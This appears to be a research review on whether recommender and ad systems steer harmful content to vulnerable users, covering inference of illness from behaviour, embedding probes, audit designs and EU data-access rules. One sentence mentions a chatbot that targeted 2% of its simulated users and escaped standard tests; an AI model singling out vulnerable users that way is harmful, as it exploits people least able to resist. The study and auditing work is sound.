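There is some evidence that people seek out this material. In a study described in the review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating. But the analysis did not separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, so some students may have had more symptoms and watched more of these videos throughout, without either causing the other.

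Some people seem to see this content without searching for it. In the survey *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, 51.7% of participants reported that they had not searched for videos about body image, diet or fitness but had come across them because of TikTok's algorithm. These answers are better evidence about searching than about the algorithm, because users cannot see why a video appeared. Someone who never searched for diet videos may still have prompted more of them by watching each one to the end.

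Researchers have paid much less attention to friends as a source of content. TikTok opens on recommended videos and puts posts from followed accounts in a secondary feed, so friends are probably a smaller source there than on Instagram. The records in the University of Melbourne's *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders* contain time-stamped links to the videos people viewed, but a link alone does not show whether the video came from a recommendation, a search or a friend's message. To find out, researchers would need the platform to record the source of each view.

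Amplification has the most support of the four. It explains why likes account for so little of the gap and why people describe getting more of the videos they could not look away from. In tests, TikTok also recommends more of what an account lingers on. The attribution claim therefore has partial support. No one has compared what the same patients would see under a different ranking system, so nobody knows how much of the gap amplification accounts for. A platform could help answer this with a holdout group, whose members it randomly keeps on an older version of its system, if that version relied less on watch time.

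Experiments provide the best evidence that the material can do harm, at least briefly. Madison Blackburn and Rachel Hogg found that women felt worse about their bodies after watching TikTok videos, as reported in Scimex's *Less than 10 mins of TikTok may be enough to make women* (2024). Videos that glamorized disordered eating had the worst effect, but even neutral videos had some. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found experiments in which eating-related videos increased preoccupation with weight or urges to vomit. It also found experiments in which videos that encourage people to accept their bodies, or to think less about them, made viewers feel better.

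A drop in body satisfaction after ten minutes is very different from a relapse, and only two of the 58 studies followed people over time. One was by Strickland and colleagues. In the other, Maes and Vandenbosch surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months and found no link between TikTok use and later changes in body image. The *TikTok and Eating Disorders* review describes that study as far too small to detect changes within individuals. The survey also measured how much the girls used TikTok, not which videos they saw.

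Illness and exposure to triggering posts could also reinforce each other. *The Association of Social Media Use and Eating Behaviour* reports interviews with seven Belgian girls aged 15 to 17 who had anorexia. Some had seen triggering posts before their diagnosis and believed that the posts had contributed to their illness. Eventually they began to look for such posts, and their feeds showed them more. If these accounts are accurate, the direction of influence may have changed over time. A survey taken at a single point would record only that the illness and the posts were both present.

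### The missing test for discovery

None of these studies compared people with and without an eating disorder who had behaved similarly on the platform, so they hardly test whether recommenders learn to target vulnerable users. The closest evidence is that likes did not explain the gap between the two groups on TikTok, but likes are only a small part of the data the system can collect.

Kruger and colleagues suggest collecting data from people who have just joined TikTok, before their behaviour has shaped the feed. Researchers could measure each person's symptoms and then record what they watched and for how long. If, among new users with the same viewing record, TikTok recommended fasting videos mainly to those with an eating disorder, that would be evidence that its recommender had learned to target vulnerable users.

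Researchers could make a rougher comparison with existing records by matching patients with healthy users who had watched similar videos for similar periods, estimating watch time from the gap between one video and the next. *A Study of Tiktok Use*, a page from Australia's National Eating Disorders Collaboration, describes a longer study that the Melbourne team has begun, which relates exposure to appearance videos to body dissatisfaction and symptoms over six months. That design could show whether exposure or symptoms tend to increase first. To test whether the recommender discovers vulnerable users, the researchers would also need to compare people with the same viewing behaviour, because after years of use a person's feed may already reflect everything her illness has led her to watch.

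## Whether platforms' systems infer health conditions

A recommender can single out people with an illness only if the illness leaves a trace in the data the platform collects. Researchers may be able to predict who is ill from this trace. The platform's own system may also encode it, in a label or an embedding, and may then use it to choose what to show. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Predicting depression from phone records does not show what Instagram's ranking model contains, and a model can contain information that never affects its rankings.

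### Predicting illness from behaviour

Researchers have been predicting depression from online activity for more than a decade. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) describes early models that used people's social media activity to estimate their risk before they reported becoming ill. Related work found possible signs of postpartum depression in new mothers' posts, such as more negative emotion and more first-person pronouns. Many people post very little, though, so a feed has to rely mainly on what they watch and when.

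*Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts* (Wang, Marchese and colleagues, 2026) tracked the phone or computer use of 1,146 German adults for six months and gave them a monthly depression questionnaire. It compared people whose symptoms were persistently moderate to severe with people who had almost none. On phones, those with persistent symptoms had longer sessions, averaging 55 minutes against 42, and did more of their activity between midnight and six in the morning, 15% against 11%. On computers, people with worse physical symptoms, such as fatigue, spent less time on news and shopping. A platform with data from only one device could therefore misjudge a user's symptoms.

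These differences are small. The behaviour that Wang and colleagues measured, together with demographics such as age, gender and income, explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in symptoms. On phones, the groups differed most clearly in session length. If session lengths in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person from the high-symptom group would have longer sessions than one from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A platform also knows the subject of each video, which would probably help it infer symptoms.

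Changes within one person may be easier to detect than differences between people. In *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) captured the screens of 145 adults every five seconds, collecting 111 million images. Day-to-day changes in the emotional tone of a person's screen predicted later changes in that person's anxiety and depression, but differences between people did not. A system might therefore detect that someone is having a worse month than usual even if it is bad at telling which of two people is depressed. That would be enough to exploit a temporary vulnerability. However, a platform has no fortnightly questionnaires to learn from, so it would need some other outcome, such as purchases.

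Search histories can also contain signs of physical illness. *Screening for cancer using a learning Internet advertising system* (Yom-Tov, 2018) studied 308 people who had searched Bing for signs of lung, breast or colon cancer and then completed a questionnaire that British doctors use to decide whom to refer to a specialist. A model using their earlier searches ranked a person with a high questionnaire score above a person with a low one about 65% of the time. It did best on colon cancer (74%) and no better than chance on breast cancer (50%). The most informative words included "pain" and "remedies", but also "boots", "movie" and "joe". Yom-Tov suggests that the unrelated words reflect demographics or habits, which would make them proxies. Some may be coincidences, given so many words and so few people.

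### Why a poor diagnosis can still be profitable

Suppose that 1% of a platform's users have an illness, and that a predictor correctly flags 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. This is considerably better than the predictors above. Among 100,000 users, it produces these results:

| | Have the illness | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
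| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |

About 93% of the flagged people do not have the illness. Depression affects about 5.7% of adults worldwide, according to Wang and colleagues, so 67% of the people the same predictor flagged for it would not be depressed. For a rule that flagged the 10% of phone users with the longest sessions, that share would be about 90% under the bell-curve assumption.

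A doctor could not treat people based on such a test, because most of the people it flagged would be healthy. A false alarm matters much less to an ad system, which loses only a slot that another ad might have used better.

Suppose the seller of a fake cure pays $30 per sale, and that 2% of ill people and 0.1% of healthy people buy after seeing the ad. The average chance of a sale is 0.24% among flagged users and 0.10% among the rest, so showing the ad is worth about $0.07 per flagged user and $0.03 per unflagged user. The shoe ad from the earlier auction is worth $0.05 for every user, so the fake cure wins only among flagged users. 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people therefore see the fake cure ad. Nearly all flagged users are healthy, but ill people are still eight times as likely as healthy people to see the ad.

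A real system would skip the flag and estimate each person's chance of buying directly from past sales, so it would never produce anything resembling a diagnosis. Weaker signals of illness change these estimates less, so they affect which ad wins only in closer auctions. They may also add little to the data the system already has. If past purchases of similar remedies predict sales far better than faint signs of illness do, the model will rely mostly on the purchases, and it would then be amplifying known behaviour rather than discovering a health condition.

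### Guessing private traits from the ads people saw

Researchers have also inferred people's traits from what platforms showed them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used ads donated by 891 Australian Facebook users, who had been shown them more than 435,000 times in total. They gave the ads to Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash without training it on these users. The model described each ad, guessed the person's traits from each browsing session, and combined its notes on all the sessions into one profile.

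| Trait | Model's accuracy | Random guesses in proportion to national figures | Always guessing the most common answer nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% | 36% |
| Age (seven bands) | 41% | 15% | 21% |
| Education | 45% | 27% | 22% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Party preference | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| Income (twelve bands) | 9% | 8% | 9% |

The age guesses were better than they look, because on average they missed by less than one band. The last column suggests that the volunteers were not typical Australians, which makes some of the baselines too easy to beat. Always guessing the nationally more common gender was right for 36% of them, so always guessing the other would have been right for about 64%, much closer to the model's 75%. The same problem probably affects party preference. The ads gave the model almost no help in choosing the exact income band.

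Chen and colleagues did not test any health trait. Their result also combines the choices of advertisers and the platform.

Film recommendations avoid this complication, because no advertiser chooses the audience. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports inferring traits of users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, from the lists of films a recommender produced for them. The best accuracy was 76% for gender, 47% for age in seven groups and 21% for occupation in 21 groups. About 72% of the people in that data set are men, so guessing "male" every time would be right about 72% of the time. A recommender's output can reveal something about a person whose traits it was never given, but the gain over a simple guess may be small even for gender, and being a man or a woman is much more common and better recorded than having any particular illness.

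### Health labels and unlabelled representations

Facebook has also used explicit health labels. In a 2023 panel study, Ali and colleagues found 6,028 interests that advertisers had used to reach the participants, including "Multiple sclerosis awareness" and "Fibromyalgia awareness". Facebook inferred interests like these from what people did.

An interest label such as "Fibromyalgia awareness" does not show that a person has the disease. It could fit a patient, a patient's sister, a nurse or someone who once gave to a charity. The data also do not prove that Facebook had attached the label to a participant. Of the ads that targeted interests, 62.7% listed more than one, so a participant who saw an ad aimed at "Fibromyalgia awareness" may have matched a different interest on the list. Because advertisers selected the labels, they are evidence about ad targeting and do not show what the delivery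 system does when an advertiser selects no interests, as was the case for about 73% of the ads in the panel.

In 2022, according to Chen and colleagues, Meta removed targeting options that referred to sensitive subjects, including health causes. Advertisers could no longer select those options, but the ranking models may still have had the information. People with multiple sclerosis may join the same patient groups, watch videos about fatigue and click on ads for cooling vests. A model trained to predict clicks would then tend to give them similar embeddings, even though no single number in an embedding represents multiple sclerosis. If some of them clicked on an ad, the model would tend to show it to the others.

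*Quantifying Mental Health from Social Media with Neural User Embeddings* (Amir, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2017) tested whether methods that learn to predict users' words also pick up signs of mental illness. The study used the tweets of 327 people who had publicly said they were diagnosed with depression, 246 who had said the same of post-traumatic stress disorder, and equal numbers of similar users for comparison. Three methods turned each person's tweets into 400 numbers, chosen to predict the words that person used. None of the methods had access to the diagnoses. For each user, the researchers then ranked all the others by how similar their numbers were to that user's.

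Users in the same group tended to rank slightly higher than others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three methods scored between 0.57 and 0.59. The embeddings carried a little information about mental illness, although nobody had put it there. The signal in a real recommender could be weaker or stronger. People who announce a diagnosis may write about their health more openly than most patients do, and a video feed records what people watch, not what they write.

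The usual way to look for such information in a recommender is a *probe*, a second model that tries to read a trait from the embeddings:

1. Researchers train a recommender on what people watched or rated, leaving out the private trait.
2. They take the embeddings of some users whose trait they know.
3. They train a classifier to predict the trait from the embedding.
4. They test the classifier on other users. If it beats a simple guess, the embeddings carry information about the trait.

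*RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an attack on privacy and cites earlier studies that accurately recovered private traits, such as gender and political views, from recommenders. It proposes a defence that trains the recommender to give different groups similarly distributed embeddings, so that a probe can predict a trait no better than chance.

A probe may not need many labelled users. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), which studies embeddings of items rather than users, cites earlier work that inferred users' gender from their ratings when only a small set of them had disclosed it. If illness were as easy to infer, a platform that knew the diagnoses of a few thousand people could estimate them for millions of others.

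None of these studies probed a major platform's working recommender for a health condition. The best evidence for Meta concerns gender and race. Its system for balancing housing ads can adjust who sees them by gender and race using embeddings alone. A successful probe for depression would show only that the information is present, and the ranking model might not use it when choosing between a casino ad and a shoe ad. Researchers could test whether it does by removing the information, as Feng and colleagues' defence is meant to do, and checking whether people with depression then see different ads.

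### When an app or website sends the condition

In the best-known legal cases about health data and advertising, another company sent the platform the health information, so the platform did not have to infer it. The US Federal Trade Commission brought two such cases in 2023. In one, against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, the Commission alleged that the company had uploaded to Facebook the contact details of people who had bought particular medicines, and had then targeted those people with health-related ads.

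Tracking code can send similar information automatically. Dent notes that Meta's pixel can reveal that a person has used an online mental health service. Dent also describes cases of National Health Service websites in Britain sharing sensitive health information with Meta.

The code can also be inside an app. Flo, a period-tracking app, contained a software development kit (a package of ready-made code) from Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women’s Menstrual Data, Jury Finds* (2025) reports that a San Francisco jury found in August 2025 that Meta had used the kit to record users' answers about whether they wanted to become pregnant and when their last period had been. Wellbank's *Jury Finds Meta Violated Flo Period Tracker Users' Privacy in Lawsuit Verdict* (2025) reports Meta's response that it does not want health information and that its terms forbid developers to send it.

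The judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Scrap Privacy Verdict Against Meta Over Health Data*. Google, Flo and the analytics company Flurry had settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the users' lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow. The users also alleged that companies had used their data for targeted advertising, but the verdict against Meta was about recording the answers and does not establish that those answers changed which ads anyone saw.

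What some people disclose can still help a system infer things about others. The Commission's second case was against BetterHelp, an online counselling service. It alleged that BetterHelp had used the email addresses of people who had been in therapy to have Facebook find similar people and advertise to them. The people Facebook found had told BetterHelp nothing. The case did not establish whether Facebook matched them on habits that distressed people share, which would be a proxy for distress, or on something else, such as age, income or an interest in self-help books.

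The same can happen without an uploaded list. When a clinic's website reports bookings as conversions, it supplies training examples, as the casino did with deposits, and the people who book probably have the condition the clinic treats. Meta, quoted by Dent, says its delivery system learns "without being explicitly programmed".

### Evidence that an ad system can select people by illness

Health researchers have tried using this mechanism to find study participants. *Health Research Using Facebook to Identify and Recruit Pregnant Women* describes a pilot study that recruited pregnant women who used e-cigarettes. The researchers installed Facebook's pixel on their website so that Facebook could show their ad to people who resembled earlier responders. The study was not randomized, so it is hard to separate the effect of Facebook's choice of audience from that of the women's own decisions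 to respond.

Yom-Tov ran a more informative experiment on Google in 2018. For four weeks, ads with titles such as "Worried you have it?" appeared to people who searched for signs of lung, breast or colon cancer. Those who clicked could fill in the same medical questionnaire as the Bing users. When a consenting person's score indicated suspected cancer, the website reported it to Google as a conversion, just as a shop would report a sale. The budget was only $15 a day, so Google had to choose among the people who made these searches.

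The conversion rate rose from almost zero to an average of 11% over the last ten days, while the number of people who saw the ads each day stayed roughly constant. Yom-Tov concludes that the ad system learned to identify people with suspected cancer. This is the most direct evidence that a commercial ad system can use signs of illness to decide who sees an ad, but it has several weaknesses.

Yom-Tov did not run a parallel campaign without the feedback, so some of the rise may have had another cause. It is also unclear what the 11% measures, because the paper describes it both as a share of the people who clicked and as a share of those who completed the questionnaire. If it is a share of those who clicked, Google's system may have learned partly to find people who finish questionnaires, since only 16% of those who clicked did so. The ads ran in at least 40 countries, so the system could also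 have favoured countries or age groups in which high scores were more common. Country and age would also be proxies, but much cruder ones than a person's past searches.

Everyone who saw the ads had already searched for the signs or diagnosis of a particular cancer, so the system did not have to find ill people among the general public. Yom-Tov also specified the target group by rewarding the system for reaching people with the condition. The seller of a fake cure would report sales instead, and nobody appears to have published a test of that case on a commercial ad platform.

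## How to test for targeting of vulnerable users

A ranking system could steer harmful material to a small group while barely changing what the average user sees. To detect this, researchers have to know which users are vulnerable. They then need a separate comparison for each of the four claims.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that a company compares two ranking models, each on a random group of users. Under the old model, harmful items make up 2% of what everyone sees. Under the new one, they make up 10% of what vulnerable users see and still 2% for everyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the overall share under the new model is:

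(0.02 × 10%) + (0.98 × 2%) = 2.16%

Vulnerable users now see five times as much harmful material, but the average across all users has risen only from 2% to 2.16%. A slight increase in everyone's exposure could produce the same average, so you can't tell from the average which happened. For a similar reason, standard tests missed the chatbot that targeted 2% of its simulated users.

The number of impressions needed in each group to detect a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is roughly:

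n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 2.16% from 2% takes about 125,000 independent impressions per group, while distinguishing 10% from 2% takes about 134 per group if the impressions come from vulnerable users.

Impressions from one person are not independent, however, because someone who has seen one fasting video is likely to see another. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of impressions per person and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With 100 impressions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 10.9. For each group, the larger test then needs about 1.4 million impressions from 13,600 people, and the smaller one needs about 1,460 impressions from 15 people.

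Recording 1,000 impressions per person instead of 100 hardly helps, because the smaller test would still need 14 people per group. The formula is only a rough guide for groups this small, but it shows why researchers gain more from recruiting extra people than from recording each one for longer. Finding 15 people with a condition that affects 2% of users would mean screening about 750 users.

### Measuring exposure and switching the ranking off

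To test the exposure claim, researchers need a record of each person's feed and a validated measure of that person's condition, such as a diagnosis or a questionnaire that clinicians have checked against diagnoses. The record should include the order of the posts, because ten fasting videos in a row may do more harm than ten spread over a month.

Platforms often measure something other than targeting. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the risk report that TikTok wrote for EU regulators in 2025. TikTok says it avoids recommending a series of similar videos on permitted themes that may become a problem when watched repeatedly. The report cites removals of videos that broke the rules as evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Isola points out that removal figures cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video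 on the same theme.

For the attribution claim, a company can switch personalized ranking off for a random group of users and show them, for example, the newest posts from accounts they follow. Because chance decides who gets which feed, differences in taste cannot explain a difference between the groups. The results might look like this:

| Harmful share of the feed | Ranking on | Ranking off |
|---|---|---|
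| Vulnerable users | 10% | 5% |
| Other users | 2% | 2% |
| Gap | 8 points | 3 points |

In this invented example, the ranking causes five of the eight points. The other three come from the accounts people follow and what those accounts post.

For ads, the company could keep the auction but use the same predicted rate for every user. In the casino example, suppose 2% of users have a predicted deposit rate of 1% and the rest have 0.1%. The average is 0.118%, so the casino's ad is worth about $0.024 for everyone and always loses to the $0.05 shoe ad. If compulsive gamblers saw more casino ads than other users only when the auction used individual predictions, those predictions caused the difference.

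*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) reports that Twitter internally compared ranked timelines with chronological ones and found that ranking amplified right-leaning political posts more than moderate ones. But Twitter could not establish which part of its system was responsible. A company that ran the same test on vulnerable users would face the same difficulty, because switching off the whole ranking system doesn't show which signal mattered.

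The test can also underestimate the effect of ranking. Someone may follow a dozen diet accounts because the ranked feed recommended them last year, and those accounts' posts would still appear in the chronological feed. A fresh account avoids this problem. On TikTok, however, most videos come from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the company would have to compare the ranked feed with something other than a chronological one, such as a feed of the most popular videos.

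Outsiders would need the platform's cooperation to run a similar test. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes that an auditor compare a user's filtered feed with a baseline feed. The auditor would choose inputs, which could describe synthetic users, have the platform run its algorithm on them, and see only the resulting feeds. Outsiders can already use paired ads to test attribution for gender and age, but not for illness, because platforms do not report which viewers are ill.

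### Catching the system before the user shows an interest

Discovery is easiest to test on new users, whom Kruger and colleagues suggested studying. Researchers would count the diet videos recommended to each person before they first searched for, followed, liked or lingered on anything about dieting, then compare the counts for people with and without an eating disorder. For some people this period may last only a few minutes, leaving few videos to count. The platform may also already have data on a new user, since tracking pixels can report a person's visits to other websites.

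If researchers instead match existing users by their engagement with dieting content, they should not also match them on signals that might act as proxies for vulnerability, such as late-night use or an interest in sad music. If two users had identical records, the system would have no basis for treating them differently, and the test could never detect whether the system had learned to find vulnerable users.

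The matching also has to use an accurate measure of engagement. If the researchers' records leave out half-second pauses and patients pause more often than healthy users, the system will have detected more interest from the patients than the researchers measured. The researchers could then mistake ordinary amplification for discovery.

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) describes an audit that avoids personal data by comparing the platform's output for pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. An auditor could construct two viewing histories with the same ten diet videos, one with normal sleeping hours and the other with activity until four every morning. If the second history produced more fasting videos, the auditor would know that the system connects sleeplessness with fasting. The auditor would need data from real people to find out whether those with eating disorders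 are the ones awake at four.

### Measuring reward and harm in the same people

To test the exploitation claim, a company needs to measure both the reward the system earned from each person and how that person fared. It can begin by comparing the model's predictions across clinical groups. If the model predicts a 1% chance of a deposit for people with a gambling disorder and 0.4% for people without one who placed as many bets last month, then the disorder, or something that accompanies it, raises the predicted reward.

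The comparison relies on predicted deposits, which may be wrong, so the company should check them against actual deposits. The predictions also include deposits that people would have made without the ad, and they don't measure harm.

A better test would randomly withhold casino ads from half of each clinical group and follow everyone for several months. Comparing the two halves of each group would show how much the ads increased deposits and whether they led to more unpaid bills, worse gambling symptoms or more regret. Lost money alone wouldn't establish harm, because a hobbyist may consider it a fair price for an enjoyable evening. If the ads brought in more from people with the disorder and left them worse off, the test would directly support the exploitation claim. It would also be easier to defend ethically, because nobody would see more casino ads than they otherwise would have.

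### Removing a trait from the model

A company can also test whether its model uses a trait that a probe can read from its embeddings. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a method for this on BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a probe to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal numbers. They deleted the directions the probe had relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well the model still predicted words, compared with the intact model's 94% accuracy.

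| Property | Probe's accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Words right after removing the property | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 13% | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

The probe identified where phrases began far more accurately than a simple guess, but the model predicted words just as well without that information. A probe could likewise detect depression in a recommender's embeddings even if the recommender would perform just as well without that information.

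Deleting almost anything can damage a model, so the last column is a control. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct labels for the deleted property. If its accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

The first control can fail. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three properties, random deletions did more damage than the intended ones for two of them. The original method had deleted more than 700 directions in each of those cases. Newer methods delete far fewer. One of them, mean projection, needs only a single direction for a trait that people either have or lack:

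w = average embedding of people with the trait − average embedding of people without it

New embedding = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] × w

h is a user's original embedding, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Afterwards, the two groups have the same average embedding. In the repeated experiment, removing grammatical relations by mean projection lowered the model's accuracy from 94% to 79%, while the same number of random deletions left it at 94%.

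A company could apply this to its recommender in four steps:

1. It recruits users who agree to share a diagnosis and checks that a probe can read the diagnosis from their embeddings.
2. It removes the diagnosis from the embeddings.
3. It ranks the same posts for the same people with the old and new embeddings.
4. It repeats the comparison with random deletions.

If fasting videos fell in the ranking for people with an eating disorder only after the second step, the model was probably using information connected with the disorder. The company should not retrain the ranking model between steps, because the test is meant to show whether the model already uses that information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes this question from whether someone could train a model to use it.

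The company could also copy the relevant part of a vulnerable user's embedding into a healthy user's. If the healthy user's feed then filled with fasting videos, the copied information would be enough to change the ranking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this kind of copying, called activation patching, as a test of whether information is sufficient to produce a behaviour.

A positive result may still point to the wrong trait. Removing information about depression from an embedding could also remove information about insomnia or unemployment, which often accompany it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that if removing either of two properties has the same effect, nobody can say which one was responsible. This may not matter much to the people affected, since a system that targets them through their insomnia still harms them.

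A negative result does not rule out targeting, because these methods delete only what a linear probe can detect, and a large ranking model may use more complicated patterns. Meta's ad system also combines the stored embedding with fresh signals, so the trait could still affect the ranking through those. A company could not get a clean comparison by retraining its recommender without the diagnosis either, because the diagnosis was never explicitly in the training data. *LEGO* (2025) makes this point about gender, race and age.

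### Letting outsiders query the platform's scores

Outside researchers would learn more if they could see the platform's predictions, and Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose a way to share these without exposing anyone's data or the platform's code. They call it platform-supported auditing:

1. The auditor recruits people whose relevant traits are known and uploads a list for each group, along with a trial post or ad.
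2. The platform calculates how relevant its system considers the item for each person.
3. It counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to the counts, and returns them.
4. The auditor tests whether the groups' scores differ.

The noise provides *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one person. For every possible result:

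Probability with the person included ≤ e^ε × probability without them

With ε = 0.2, including or excluding any one person can make a result at most 22% more likely. The platform achieves this by adding noise to each count. The noise moves the count up or down by an average of five people, which matters little in a group of 2,000.

Imana and colleagues calculate that protecting privacy means auditing about four times as many people. With two groups, 100 possible scores and 95% confidence, an auditor checking for a 20-point gap between the groups in the share of people who receive any given score would need 1,879 people per group, compared with 450 without the privacy noise. Halving the gap quadruples the number needed, so a 10-point gap would take about 7,500 per group. These are worst-case guarantees, and an ordinary statistical test may need fewer people. But recruiting thousands of people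 with a gambling disorder is much harder than recruiting thousands of men and women, the groups in the researchers' example.

Competing advertisers do not confound the audit, because it examines the score rather than the outcome of the auction. The audit alone would not separate discovery from amplification. An auditor could reduce this problem by recruiting volunteers who also donate their viewing history, then uploading groups with the same record of watching diet videos.

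This design would miss temporary vulnerability. To make scores comparable, the platform would hold constant factors such as the time of day and how long someone has been logged in. The audit would therefore not detect a system that raises a casino ad's score for a person who is still scrolling at four in the morning.

The audit also depends on the platform running the same algorithm it uses for real feeds. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. They argue that a legal duty would discourage cheating, citing the penalties Volkswagen faced for violating emissions rules, but Volkswagen's violations also show that a company may cheat despite such a duty. When they proposed the audit, they had not yet tried it with a platform.

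### Data donation and the EU's access law

Data donation needs much less cooperation from the platform, and it is the most practical test of exposure if volunteers also complete a clinical questionnaire. But a donated record leaves out the posts that the recommender scored but didn't show, along with their scores. Browser extensions also miss most social media use because it happens in phone apps. Imana and colleagues cite a figure that 98.3% of Facebook users use its phone app.

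In the European Union, researchers can request more data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which covers services with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), they can ask the platform for data that are already public. Under Article 40(4), they can ask a national regulator for access to non-public data to study a "systemic risk", which includes harm to minors. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most of these applications because most of the large platforms have their European base there. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

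The route to non-public data opened in October 2025. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

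In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain why their request for TikTok data on paid political content failed. They applied on the day the portal opened and learned about 80 working days later that they had failed five of seven criteria. They had not sufficiently documented their data security, their independence from commercial interests, or their need for the data and time periods they requested. They also failed to prove that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start. A study that links TikTok records to psychiatric diagnoses would presumably need an even stronger case.

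If regulators grant access, the most useful data may be the results of experiments that platforms have already run. Bruns reports that researchers have asked for these results. A platform that once switched off watch-time signals for a random group could supply much of the evidence for attribution. But its records would not include diagnoses, so researchers would still need patients who agree to link their accounts to their health information. The prospects for access are no better in Britain than in the EU. An expert taskforce there concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

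### Identifying the people a test should protect

Every test described here requires someone to know which users are vulnerable. A list of people with gambling disorders would be valuable to a casino and dangerous if leaked, and the platform should not have it either.

Platform-supported auditing can still reveal to the platform which users are vulnerable. Its noise keeps the auditor from learning what the platform knows, but the auditor still uploads each group separately. If a list comes with a casino ad and a request for a comparison, the platform may guess what the people on it have in common. Imana and colleagues' proposal does not cover risks from the platform itself, but they cite a method by Segal and colleagues that uses encryption to check a model's fairness without showing its owner the auditor's data. Adapting that method to ranking systems could let a hospital or university run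 the test without disclosing diagnoses to the platform.

An auditor who estimates vulnerability from behaviour to avoid relying on diagnoses has to build the same predictor that the audit is supposed to look for, and will overlook people who leave little behavioural data. *Into the Unknown* points out a similar problem with gender labels on Google. The people Google cannot label are more likely to have a small online footprint, which is associated with lower income, so an audit that drops them leaves out some of the people who could be harmed most.

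Asking for consent is fairer than the voter-record method, which enrolled people in ad experiments without their knowledge. It also changes who takes part. Someone in the middle of a gambling binge is unlikely to answer a recruitment notice, and someone hiding an eating disorder from their family may not want a record of it. Clinics could invite patients in treatment, but those patients may be past their worst period, and the feeds they donate may no longer resemble the ones they had then.

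## How such targeting could be constrained

Companies and regulators have tried several ways to keep ranking systems from steering harmful material to vulnerable people. Engineers designed many of these methods for other problems, such as discrimination in housing ads, and there is little evidence of how well they protect people with an illness or an addiction.

### Deleting sensitive labels

Deleting a sensitive targeting category stops advertisers from selecting it but leaves its proxies in place. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) reports that Facebook removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, after legal settlements over discrimination and public pressure about political ads. Over the same period, Meta introduced Advantage+ audiences, a tool that finds likely customers for advertisers who specify no interests or demographics. It relies on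 users' past conversions and browsing, and on how similar users reacted to ads. It could therefore still reach people with an illness after the category for that illness has been removed.

A company could go further and remove information about users' conditions from its embeddings, as in the tests of whether a model uses a trait. It would need data from users who had disclosed a diagnosis for each condition it wanted to cover, and patterns too complex for a linear probe to detect would remain. The remedies from the training experiments, penalizing preference shifts and filtering training data, were also incomplete.

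### Excluding products and people

A ban on a type of product requires no information about users, but the platform has to recognize the product. The illegal casinos among Meta's advertisers show how often platforms fail to do so. For legal gambling, a platform can set conditions instead. In an undated guide on the website of Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, Facebook tells betting companies that they need its written permission to advertise, must submit their licences, and may target only adults.

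The guide also describes exclusion lists. A betting company uploads identifiers for customers it knows to be vulnerable, and software scrambles the identifiers before they reach Facebook. Facebook matches the scrambled identifiers to profiles and does not show the company's ads to the people it identifies.

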